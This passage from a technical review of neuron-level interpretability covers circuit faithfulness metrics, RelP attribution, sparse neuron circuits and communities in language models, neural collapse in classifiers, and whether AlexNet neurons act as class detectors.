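They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving all others alone:

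completeness = (m(all but C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with every neuron averaged. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If two neurons both encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But removing that circuit changes nothing, because the other neuron remains, so completeness is also 1, which is a bad score.

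These scores cover only the neurons that determine whether the verb is singular or plural, not all the neurons the model needs to predict "does". A verb comes next in every test sentence, so a neuron that signals "verb" still does so when its activation is set to the average. The test also leaves the attention layers running.

### Counting before the down projection

Earlier circuit studies made neurons look much worse than SAE features because their neuron baseline measured an MLP's output after the down projection. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this step and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

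They think this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs do not. This would matter because a neuron's output vector generally has non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the stream, so describing its contribution takes thousands of coordinates but only one neuron.

This removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features. The rest came from how researchers chose which neurons to include.

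### Choosing neurons with RelP

Removing every neuron in turn would take far too long, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient ∂m/∂v is how fast m changes as a neuron's activation v changes slightly. For a pair of sentences x and x′, a simple estimate of the neuron's effect is:

estimated effect = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

This estimate is exact if everything after the neuron is linear, but in a real network the gradient can change between the two activations. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between them. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each of which needs its own backward pass, and the estimates can still be noisy in deep models.

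RelP needs only one backward pass. It holds parts of each nonlinear step constant at their values on the current input. SiLU, for example, is z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and RelP holds σ(z) constant. At z = −1.28, SiLU is at its lowest point and its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives z a contribution of zero. RelP gives −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is SiLU's actual output. RelP also holds constant the attention weights and the number the model divides the residual stream by when rescaling it.

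Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two sums together. If the factors are 3 and 4, each factor times its gradient is 12. These add up to 24, but the product is only 12. RelP halves both values, so each factor gets a credit of 6. These changes affect only the estimates, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron twice if it mattered at two positions in the sentence. That total is less than one in 2,000 of the 458,752 neurons Llama has at a single position. The circuit was about as small as those built from SAE features, and using neurons avoids the SAEs' reconstruction errors and the need to train them. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without paired sentences, which matters because most real behaviour does not come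 with such pairs.

A person could study 200 neurons one at a time, but there are too many connections between neurons to study this way. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, which can have up to 500,000 connections between them, and kept the connections with the largest estimated effects. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

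A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out that the state is Texas and then recalling that its capital is Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used learned features to find signs of both steps in another model. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

RelP found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logit of the model's top five tokens. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state.

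They also tried changing a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, on 50 such questions. This neuron belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its automatically generated description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

This is good evidence that the model works out the state as a step toward naming the capital, and that a few readable neurons can control the result. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their clear descriptions and left out the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Shone and Dunlap find that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong.

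### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Cammarata's essay includes a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons makes the model answer "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary.

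Yavuz tested three smaller models on a similar question, who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each model, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

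Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was much more common when the model initially had only a small preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a large one (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The difference makes sense because a small effect is enough to change an answer that was already close. The number of neurons needed to change an answer therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as on how it computes the answer.

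### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues studied how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text rather than for one behaviour. In each layer of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

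A loss of 2.0 would rise to about 2.06, making the right token about 6% less likely on a typical prediction. But the average loss would rise by the same amount if 98% of predictions stayed the same and the right token became 18 times less likely in the other 2%. Those large errors could fall on the unusual inputs that testingthewaters wants researchers to test.

The model also has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and didn't count its neurons. inneratom-ai calculates that including them raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to about 12% for the same loss.

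inneratom-ai also repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the *number* it needed was about 20 times as large:

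| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons matters more than the share to someone trying to read a computation, and here the number is far too large. Part of the increase may come from how the test sets its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of the loss requires them to stay closer to their original predictions. That alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

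The counts of 286,000 neurons and 200 neurons are compatible because they are for different tasks. The 200 neurons in the agreement circuit only have to select between two forms of a verb, while every other neuron is held at an average that suits the sentence. The 286,000 neurons have to support everything the model does for a token, including keeping track of the topic and ruling out thousands of other words, while all other neurons are set to zero. A large model could carry out many small computations at once, each with a few hundred neurons. You could then understand any one of them without being able to explain the whole prediction.

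Small sets of neurons can also matter for a whole domain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores for a domain hurt performance in that domain more than in others. This held whether the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input. The result shows that these neurons are important for the domain, but not that they would be enough without the other neurons.

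### What routing contributes

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router excludes most neurons before the strong activations are counted. This may be one reason Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs only 12% of its active neurons while the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to routing.

Routing may also affect how interpretable neurons are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used k-sparse probes to compare neurons in experts with neurons in dense models. The expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router chose a smaller part of the model for each token. Part of this difference may arise because the router sorts tokens, as in the two models inneratom-ai checked.

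A model can have clearer neurons without depending on fewer of them for a computation. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) tested a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on their knowledge of relations between things after ablating the most important 1% of MLP neurons in each. The dense model's score fell by about 96%, and the mixture-of-experts model's fell by about 35%. The mixture-of-experts model seems to have spread this knowledge over more neurons or had more spare copies of it.

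### Groups of neurons that recur

A circuit for one behaviour is more useful if the model uses the same neurons again elsewhere. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing the behaviours in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they took the model's most likely next token, with probability p, and scored every neuron at the last position:

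score = |activation × ∂ log p / ∂ activation|

Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together across the prompts. Two neurons that appear often will sometimes appear together by chance, so the researchers linked only pairs that did so much more often than their separate frequencies predicted. They then used an algorithm to divide the network of links into closely connected groups, which they call communities. They ran the algorithm at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were important on more than a fifth of prompts.

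A group of neurons could appear together without doing anything useful together, so they tested each community on new prompts with three ablations:

| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other MLP neurons in the same layers, except "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in those layers, except "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

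The layer test is there because a community would easily pass the sufficiency test in layers that the model did not need for that prompt. The measure of change is the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q:

KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

The KL divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the model had been certain of one token, a KL of 0.2 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to about 82%, and a KL of 0.7 to about 50%.

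One community of six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without these neurons it is "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing all 86,016 neurons in those six layers except these six and four "always on" neurons hardly changed the prediction (median KL 0.053).

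Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the four gave a median of 3.15, less than the damage from removing the six alone. The other neurons may promote words that would be wrong after "an", and the six may normally outweigh them.

No single neuron in the six-neuron community is essential. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of these neurons on 100 prompts. When they kept only neuron 11888 of layer 14 from the community, the mean KL was 0.68, compared with 4.56 when they removed all six. Yet removing only that neuron barely changed the prediction, because the other five could compensate. By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37.

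### Prompts that the communities leave unexplained

The communities passed all three tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and for at least twelve layers at once on 3.3%. When the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, the shuffled groups passed for at least one layer on about 3% of prompts. The real communities therefore do much better than chance, but they leave around nine in ten prompts unexplained. Even on the prompts where they pass, they may explain only one layer's contribution, with the rest of the model running normally.

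The successes also mostly involve simple behaviours. Of the explained prompts that the researchers classified, 31.3% involved common phrases such as "each other", and 19.6% involved holding back a particular word. Retrieval and computation accounted for only 2.9%. A language model assigned these labels, so some may be wrong.

Some of the unexplained prompts may depend on many neurons, but this method may be unable to explain others. It examines only the last position, so it misses computations spread over several words. It excludes the last two layers, where importance seemed less concentrated in a few neurons even on single prompts. It can also miss behaviours that were rare in the ten million prompts. Small groups of neurons may therefore explain more of the model than the 10.3% found with this method.

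The method also puts each neuron in only one community at each level of detail. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) lets groups overlap. It approximates a layer's activations as sums of learned patterns, each with weights on only a few neurons. The patterns for different weekdays shared a core set of neurons, and a few other neurons distinguished the days. An algorithm that puts each neuron in only one group would have to merge the weekdays or give the shared neurons to one of them.

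### What the weak activations may be doing

A dense model needs many neurons partly because it performs worse without its weaker activations. If these weaker activations carry information in ways that nobody can describe, interpreting the strong ones will explain only part of the computation. But removing the weaker activations could also hurt performance for other reasons.

Weak activations may together act mainly as a constant. When Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, the model's margin on questions about capital cities fell by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same every time. Those 12 neurons were not especially weak, but thousands of weak activations could add up to a similar constant. Removing that constant would hurt the model even if it carried no information about the current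 token.

Other weak activations may be noise from features that overlap in the residual stream. Anthropic researchers use the term "interference weights" for connections that arise from such overlap and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Removing this noise should do little damage and might help.

The computation would be hardest to read if many weak activations each carried a little useful information. Suppose each of the 3,776 activations that Tigges and colleagues removed in a layer changes a logit by 0.01. If they all push the same way, the total is about 38, which would overwhelm almost anything else. If their signs are random, the total is typically only about 0.6. We can't tell from the sizes of the activations alone which case is closer to the truth.

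A few weak activations may also matter a lot. Tigges and colleagues describe "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", presumably those where both of a gated neuron's sums are negative. These activations are usually small because SiLU barely goes below zero, so a test that keeps only the largest activations will tend to remove them. Ranking by size also worked badly for Shilov and colleagues. In a smaller comparison, communities built from the largest activations covered 2.7% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for those built from activation times gradient.

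A network can do some language tasks without weak activations. The network in *Sparse Transformer* uses at most 40 neurons per token, and it predicts simple stories as well as an ordinary network with 5,120 neurons. But its training forced it to use so few neurons. An ordinary network may have learned to use its weak activations because they were available.

Researchers could test whether weak activations carry information about the particular text by replacing each one with that neuron's average over the tokens on which it is weak, instead of with zero. If the extra loss from zeroing disappeared, the weak activations would have mattered only as a constant and would not need explaining token by token. If much of it remained, they would be carrying information about the text.

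The next step would be to restore the real activations in order of their effect on the output, as estimated by a method such as RelP, and count how many it takes to recover the loss. If a few hundred were enough, the computation would be compact, and the high counts would be a result of ranking neurons by activation size. If it took tens of thousands, the information would be spread out. Researchers could then check whether it was readable by giving the weak activations the simulation test that Tigges and colleagues ran on strong ones. These tests should cover reasoning problems and rare facts as well as ordinary text, with the loss reported for each token so that averaging does not obscure a few badly damaged predictions.

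## Why the last hidden layer of a classifier sorts inputs by class

In most layers, nobody can predict how many computations a neuron will take part in. The last hidden layer of an image classifier is easier to reason about because its activations are used only to raise and lower the scores of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have worked out that, under certain conditions, this works best when each active neuron responds to only one class.

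### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images, because the loss keeps falling as the network grows more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the last hidden layer during this late phase. They found that four things happen together, and named the combination neural collapse:

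- All training images of a class get nearly the same activations, so the class shrinks towards one point, its average.
- The class averages become equally far from their common centre and equally far from one another.
- The output weights for each class come to point the same way as that class's average, measured from the centre.
- The network ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest average.

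They trained 480 convolutional networks of three kinds (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to a part of ImageNet with 600 images per class. Each network trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data. They also proved that, if the output weights are the best ones for the activations, the last two properties follow from the first two.

The second property fixes the angle between classes. Take the average activations of each of the K classes and subtract the centre, which is the mean of those averages. The resulting K vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. If each has length r and every pair meets at the same angle θ, then

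0 = K r² + K(K − 1) r² cos θ

and therefore cos θ = −1/(K − 1). Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and four form a tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the centred averages are almost perpendicular.

Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if centred vectors have equal lengths, their *average* pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1) however they are arranged, even if the network has learned nothing. The test is therefore whether every pair has that cosine. Papyan and colleagues checked this, and the differences between pairs shrank during training.

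### One geometry, two kinds of neuron

If collapse is complete, a neuron has the same value for every input in a class, so it cannot respond more to cat pictures that show a snout than to those that don't. But the geometry does not determine how many classes activate a neuron, because rotating all the activations can change that number while leaving every distance and angle the same.

Here are two ways for six neurons to represent three classes:

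| Class | Separate neurons | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Car | (0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3) | (2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0) |

In both versions, the mean of the three classes is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting it from the separate version gives (2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1) for cats and (−1, −1, 2, 2, −1, −1) for cars. Their dot product is −6 and each has squared length 12, so the cosine is −1/2, the value the formula gives for three classes. In the shared version, the dot product is −2 and the squared length is 4, so the cosine is again −1/2. Both versions show perfect neural collapse, but in the shared version every neuron responds to two classes.

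The two differ *before* centring. The dot product of the cat and car averages is 0 in the separate version and 4 in the shared one. For non-negative activations, this difference decides everything:

(average of class A) · (average of class B) = sum over neurons of (average on A × average on B)

No term in this sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Each neuron must then have an average of zero on at least one of the two classes. Because its outputs are never negative, the neuron must output zero on every image of that class. So if all the uncentred class averages are perpendicular to one another, no neuron is active for more than one class. This holds even if the images within a class still differ.

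### Why training might make the averages perpendicular

Two lists of non-negative numbers can be at most 90 degrees apart, so perpendicular averages are as far apart in angle as a ReLU layer can make them. They also need smaller activations to keep the classes the same distance apart. The shared version matches the separate version's distances only if we multiply its activations by √3, and its squared activations for each class then add up to 30, compared with 18 in the separate version. Any pressure towards small activations therefore favours separate neurons.

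Tirer and Bruna (2022) proved theorems based on this kind of reasoning in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*. They let training choose each image's last-layer activations freely, as if the earlier layers could produce any values, and penalised large weights and activations. With squared error as the loss and no constants added to the output scores, the best solution has perpendicular class averages. With free constants, the best class averages are centred on zero. A ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, so their class averages can be centred on zero only if every output is zero. When they added a ReLU to the version without constants, the class averages were again perpendicular, given a technical assumption that held in all their simulations.

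In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) show that when activations can be negative, the uncentred class averages become perpendicular only as training penalises the output constants more heavily, so collapse does not automatically make them perpendicular.

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, extended the result for non-negative activations to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and to classes of unequal size. The class averages stay perpendicular, but their lengths differ. A class with too few images can end up with no active neurons. Three kinds of real network approached the predicted structure, but Dang and colleagues trained them with a direct penalty on activations, which ordinary training does not include.

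These proofs do not take the images into account. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) does so for networks with one hidden layer, but only for data whose classes are already well separated.

### What labelling, probing and ablation should find

Suppose a network has collapsed completely and its classes have separate neurons. The images that activate a neuron most will all belong to one class, and the best description of the neuron will be the name of that class. A probe on that neuron alone will detect the class perfectly. Setting the neuron to zero will affect only that class, since the neuron was already at zero for the others.

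The first two results would not prove that the neurons are separate. In the shared version, neuron 5 has the value 2 for cats, 1 for ships and 0 for cars. Its top images are all cats, and a threshold of 1.5 picks out cats without error.

Ablation does tell the two apart. Collapse makes the output weights proportional to the centred averages, so we can compute the margin by which the right class beats the runner-up:

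| | Cat image | Car image | Ship image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons, intact | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Shared neurons, intact | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Neuron 5 set to zero | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Removing the separate neuron halves the margin for cats and changes nothing else. Removing the shared neuron reduces the margins for both cats and ships, but neither removal changes which class the network predicts.

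The theory also predicts that a neuron can look polysemantic only because of how the classes were defined. If labelers put airplanes and dogs in one class, a neuron for that class should fire on both. It would carry one feature for the network's task, but anyone looking at the images that activate it most would see two unrelated things.

### How far real networks go

In *Topological Neural Collapse* (November 2026), Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto came close to directly testing whether each neuron in the last hidden layer responds to only one class. They trained ReLU networks with six dense hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, using squared error, and counted how many neurons in the last hidden layer were silent on every training image of a class. If no neuron responded to more than one of the K classes, at least (K − 1)/K of the layer would be silent for the average class.

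| Image collection | Classes | Silent, earlier in training | Silent, at the end | Silent if no neuron were shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 14% | 26% | at least 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 10% | 29% | at least 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3% | 24% | at least 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6% | 56% | at least 99% |

The change is in the predicted direction, but these networks are far from having separate neurons for each class, even though the variation within classes had almost vanished. In the networks with ten classes, a typical neuron was active for about seven. However, a single weak activation among thousands of images is enough for a neuron to count as active, so the class averages may be closer to perpendicular than the table suggests.

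Many networks do not collapse this far. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original 2020 measurements, the variation within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variation between classes on MNIST, but larger than the variation between classes on ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps in ResNet-50 on two photo datasets or in BERT on two text datasets.

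Collapse on training images does not always carry over to new images, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Neurons near the output may therefore look cleaner if they are labeled with training images rather than new ones.

The small variation that remains within a class can still contain a lot of information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The activations collapsed into five groups, but each group contained two smaller ones, which were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues clustered the activations within each group, trained a linear classifier on the clusters, and recovered the original ten classes with 93%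 accuracy on new images. A probe next to the output can therefore detect a distinction that the network was never trained to make and that barely affects its scores.

### More classes than neurons

A layer with n neurons has room for at most n perpendicular class averages. The centred arrangement with equal angles needs almost as much room, since it allows at most n + 1 classes. Image classifiers usually meet these limits, and language models, whose classes are the tokens of their vocabulary, miss them by a wide margin:

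| Model | Classes | Numbers read by the final linear map |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,000 | 4,096 |
| InceptionV1 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| GPT-style model trained on children's stories | 29,233 | 64 to 1,024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128,000 | 4,096 |

InceptionV1's last hidden layer has barely enough neurons to give each class its own. If the layer had collapsed completely, with separate neurons for each class, at least 976 classes would have exactly one neuron each.

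*A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) shows that when classes outnumber dimensions, the ideal arrangement minimizes the greatest similarity between any two classes. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions, from the toy models of superposition, is one such arrangement.

Language models also break the other conditions under which collapse normally appears. Some tokens are far more common than others, models make only a few passes through their training text, and the same context can have different continuations (Wu and Papyan, 2024, *Linguistic Collapse*). In the children's stories Wu and Papyan used, "Once upon a time" is followed by a comma only three-quarters of the time. They trained models of 3.4 to 205 million parameters and measured all four properties of collapse. In larger and longer-trained models, contexts with the same next token varied less, the class averages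 were more evenly spread out, and the models' predictions agreed more often with the nearest class average. But the output weights did not line up with the class averages.

The first of these trends may partly reflect how Wu and Papyan measured it. They divided the variation within classes by the squared distance between class averages, which gives a relative measure, and then divided by the squared distance again. Making every activation ten times larger would leave the relative variation unchanged but lower their score a hundredfold. Abrahao found that a measure of this kind had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the 2026 study.

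Abrahao instead measured shares of the total variation in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Near the end of the model, variation among contexts followed by the same token made up 79% to 91% of the total in 13 of the models and 69% in GPT-2 XL. Complete collapse would make this share zero. The share showed no consistent trend with model size.

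A good language model cannot collapse completely. Suppose a comma is certain to come next in one context and has a 75% chance in another. If both contexts produced the same final vector, the model would have to give the comma the same probability in both. So the vectors must differ, even when a comma comes next each time. Abrahao proves that, for a pair of tokens, the more the context affects which of the two comes next, the more the vectors have to vary.

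The argument for separate neurons would not apply to language models even if their vocabularies were small. The unembedding acts on the residual stream, whose coordinates can be negative and form no privileged basis. Neural collapse would constrain the directions of tokens in that stream, but many different combinations of neurons in the last MLP could still produce those directions.

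## What neurons in the last layers of image classifiers respond to

Under the right conditions, neural collapse would leave each neuron in an image classifier's last hidden layer responding to a single class. There is also an older, simpler reason to expect specialised neurons there. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted that networks trained on different photographs learn much the same features in their first layer, mostly striped patches and blobs of colour, while the last layer has to be specific to the task. Features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between. Estimates of how specific they are by the last hidden layer depend a great deal on the measure used.

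### Looking for class detectors in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked for neurons in AlexNet that detect one class. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then studied 233 neurons from the fifth convolutional layer, 2,738 from the first dense layer and 2,239 from the second, which is the last hidden layer. Network Dissection does not work on dense layers, so they compared activations with the class labels of whole images, using several measures, including these four:

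| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that come from one class |
| Class selectivity | (average on one class − average on the rest) / (sum of the two averages) |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of a class that activates the neuron more than any image outside the class |
| Informedness | At the best threshold, share of the class above it minus share of all other images above it |

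The measures disagreed widely. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Recall at perfect precision was at most 0.08 in all three layers. The neuron that reached 0.08 looks like a Monarch butterfly detector by its selectivity (0.9) or its precision (0.97), but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did.

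A neuron can have high class selectivity even if it doesn't fire on most images of its class. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and it fires on 10% of the images in one class and 0.5% of all other images. Its average activations are 1 and 0.05, so its selectivity is (1 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.05), or about 0.9. With 1,000 classes of equal size, 98% of its firings would be on images from the other 999 classes. Morcos and colleagues used this measure when they found that removing selective neurons did little damage, and they would have counted this neuron as highly selective.

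Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on only 60 images. For neuron 1199 in the first dense layer, 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly are Monarchs. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs in the collection, and another 72 Monarchs do not activate the neuron at all.

### What the false alarms mean

Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet and similar classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, is in a dense layer and responds to monarch butterflies, but they report that over 99% of the images that activate it above its best threshold show something else.

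Their other numbers imply a slightly lower figure. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other images, or about 65,000, can be above the threshold. There are at most 1,241 Monarchs above it, so at most about 98% of the images above the threshold are false alarms. The share is this high mainly because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. In a test with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, the same threshold would be right more than 95% of the time. Bau and colleagues used a balanced test of that kind for ski resorts, which is one reason their neurons look so much better.

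Gale and colleagues acknowledge that whether 0.91 is good enough to call a neuron a "detector" is partly a question of terminology. The best neurons carry a lot of information about one class, but one of them alone isn't enough to identify the class reliably. The result is weaker evidence against interpretable neurons in general than against class detectors. A neuron that responded to orange wings with black veins would have a clear role, but if it were judged as a Monarch detector, its responses to other butterflies with such wings would count as false alarms. Gale and colleagues suggest that neuron 1199 responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

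They found a similar gap in a version of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) trained on ImageNet. The neuron that Network Dissection had scored highest for buses had zero precision for them, although buses activated it more than other images did on average. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so part of the gap could come from street scenes that contain a bus but have another label. Also, Network Dissection has a low cutoff for calling a neuron a detector, so this neuron may respond to something that buses share with other things.

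Bowers and colleagues had earlier studied small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, and found neurons that separated one letter or word perfectly from all others. These neurons appeared when the network had to remember a series of words, but not when it learned words individually. If several words share neurons, their combined activations can be ambiguous, so a network that has to hold several words at once benefits from separate neurons. An image classifier identifies only one image at a time, which may be why AlexNet has no such neurons. This fits the toy models of superposition, in which features that often occur together tend to get perpendicular directions. But the recurrent networks were also far smaller than AlexNet, which could explain the difference.

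### Output units as an answer key

Nobody knows in advance what a hidden neuron responds to, so it is hard to tell whether a bad label comes from the neuron or from the labelling method. The correct label for an output unit is known, because training pushes the unit for "goldfish", for example, to be high on goldfish and low on everything else. A method that gives that unit another label is wrong.

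Gale and colleagues included output units when they tested how well people could name units from artificial images. For each unit, they generated 100 images that activated it strongly, using a second network to keep the images realistic. At least five volunteers looked at each set, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they did.

| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object | Viewers' name matched the class of the unit's strongest image |
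|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional | 4.3% | 34% |
| First dense | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output | 59.3% | 95% |

The last two columns of numbers cover different sets of neurons because the researchers compared names only for neurons where enough viewers saw an object. For one neuron in the fifth convolutional layer, viewers said "dogs" and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

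For about 41% of the units in the output row, too few viewers saw a common object, even though each unit has a known class. The method could therefore also miss a hidden neuron's clear role. But this error rate is too low to explain the results for hidden neurons. If the method missed objects equally often in the first dense layer, correcting for this would raise the share of neurons with a common object from 3% to about 5%.

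These figures also seem to conflict with Bau and colleagues, who found an acceptable human description for 76% of the neurons in an AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, but the two studies set different tasks. Gale and colleagues told viewers to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, while Bau and colleagues accepted any phrase that described most of the patches. A neuron that responds to stripes could therefore pass Bau and colleagues' test but would fail Gale and colleagues' test. Bau and colleagues also used patches of real photographs and a network trained on scenes.

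Researchers can use output units to check automatic labeling methods in the same way. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons using CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP scores how well each word on a list fits each image, and the method picks the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations on the same images. Running the method on output units shows how often the chosen word is the right class or one close to it.

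A method that fails on output units is unlikely to be reliable on hidden neurons, but success on output units is weaker evidence because they are easier to label. Each output unit corresponds to one class, whose name researchers can include in the list of possible labels, whereas a hidden neuron may respond to part of an object or to a mixture of features. A method that always returns a single word could do very well on output units and still miss every mixture in the previous layer. Researchers could test for this by adding the scores of two output units, such as "goldfish" and "sports car", and checking whether the method reports both.

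### Choosing from two million labels

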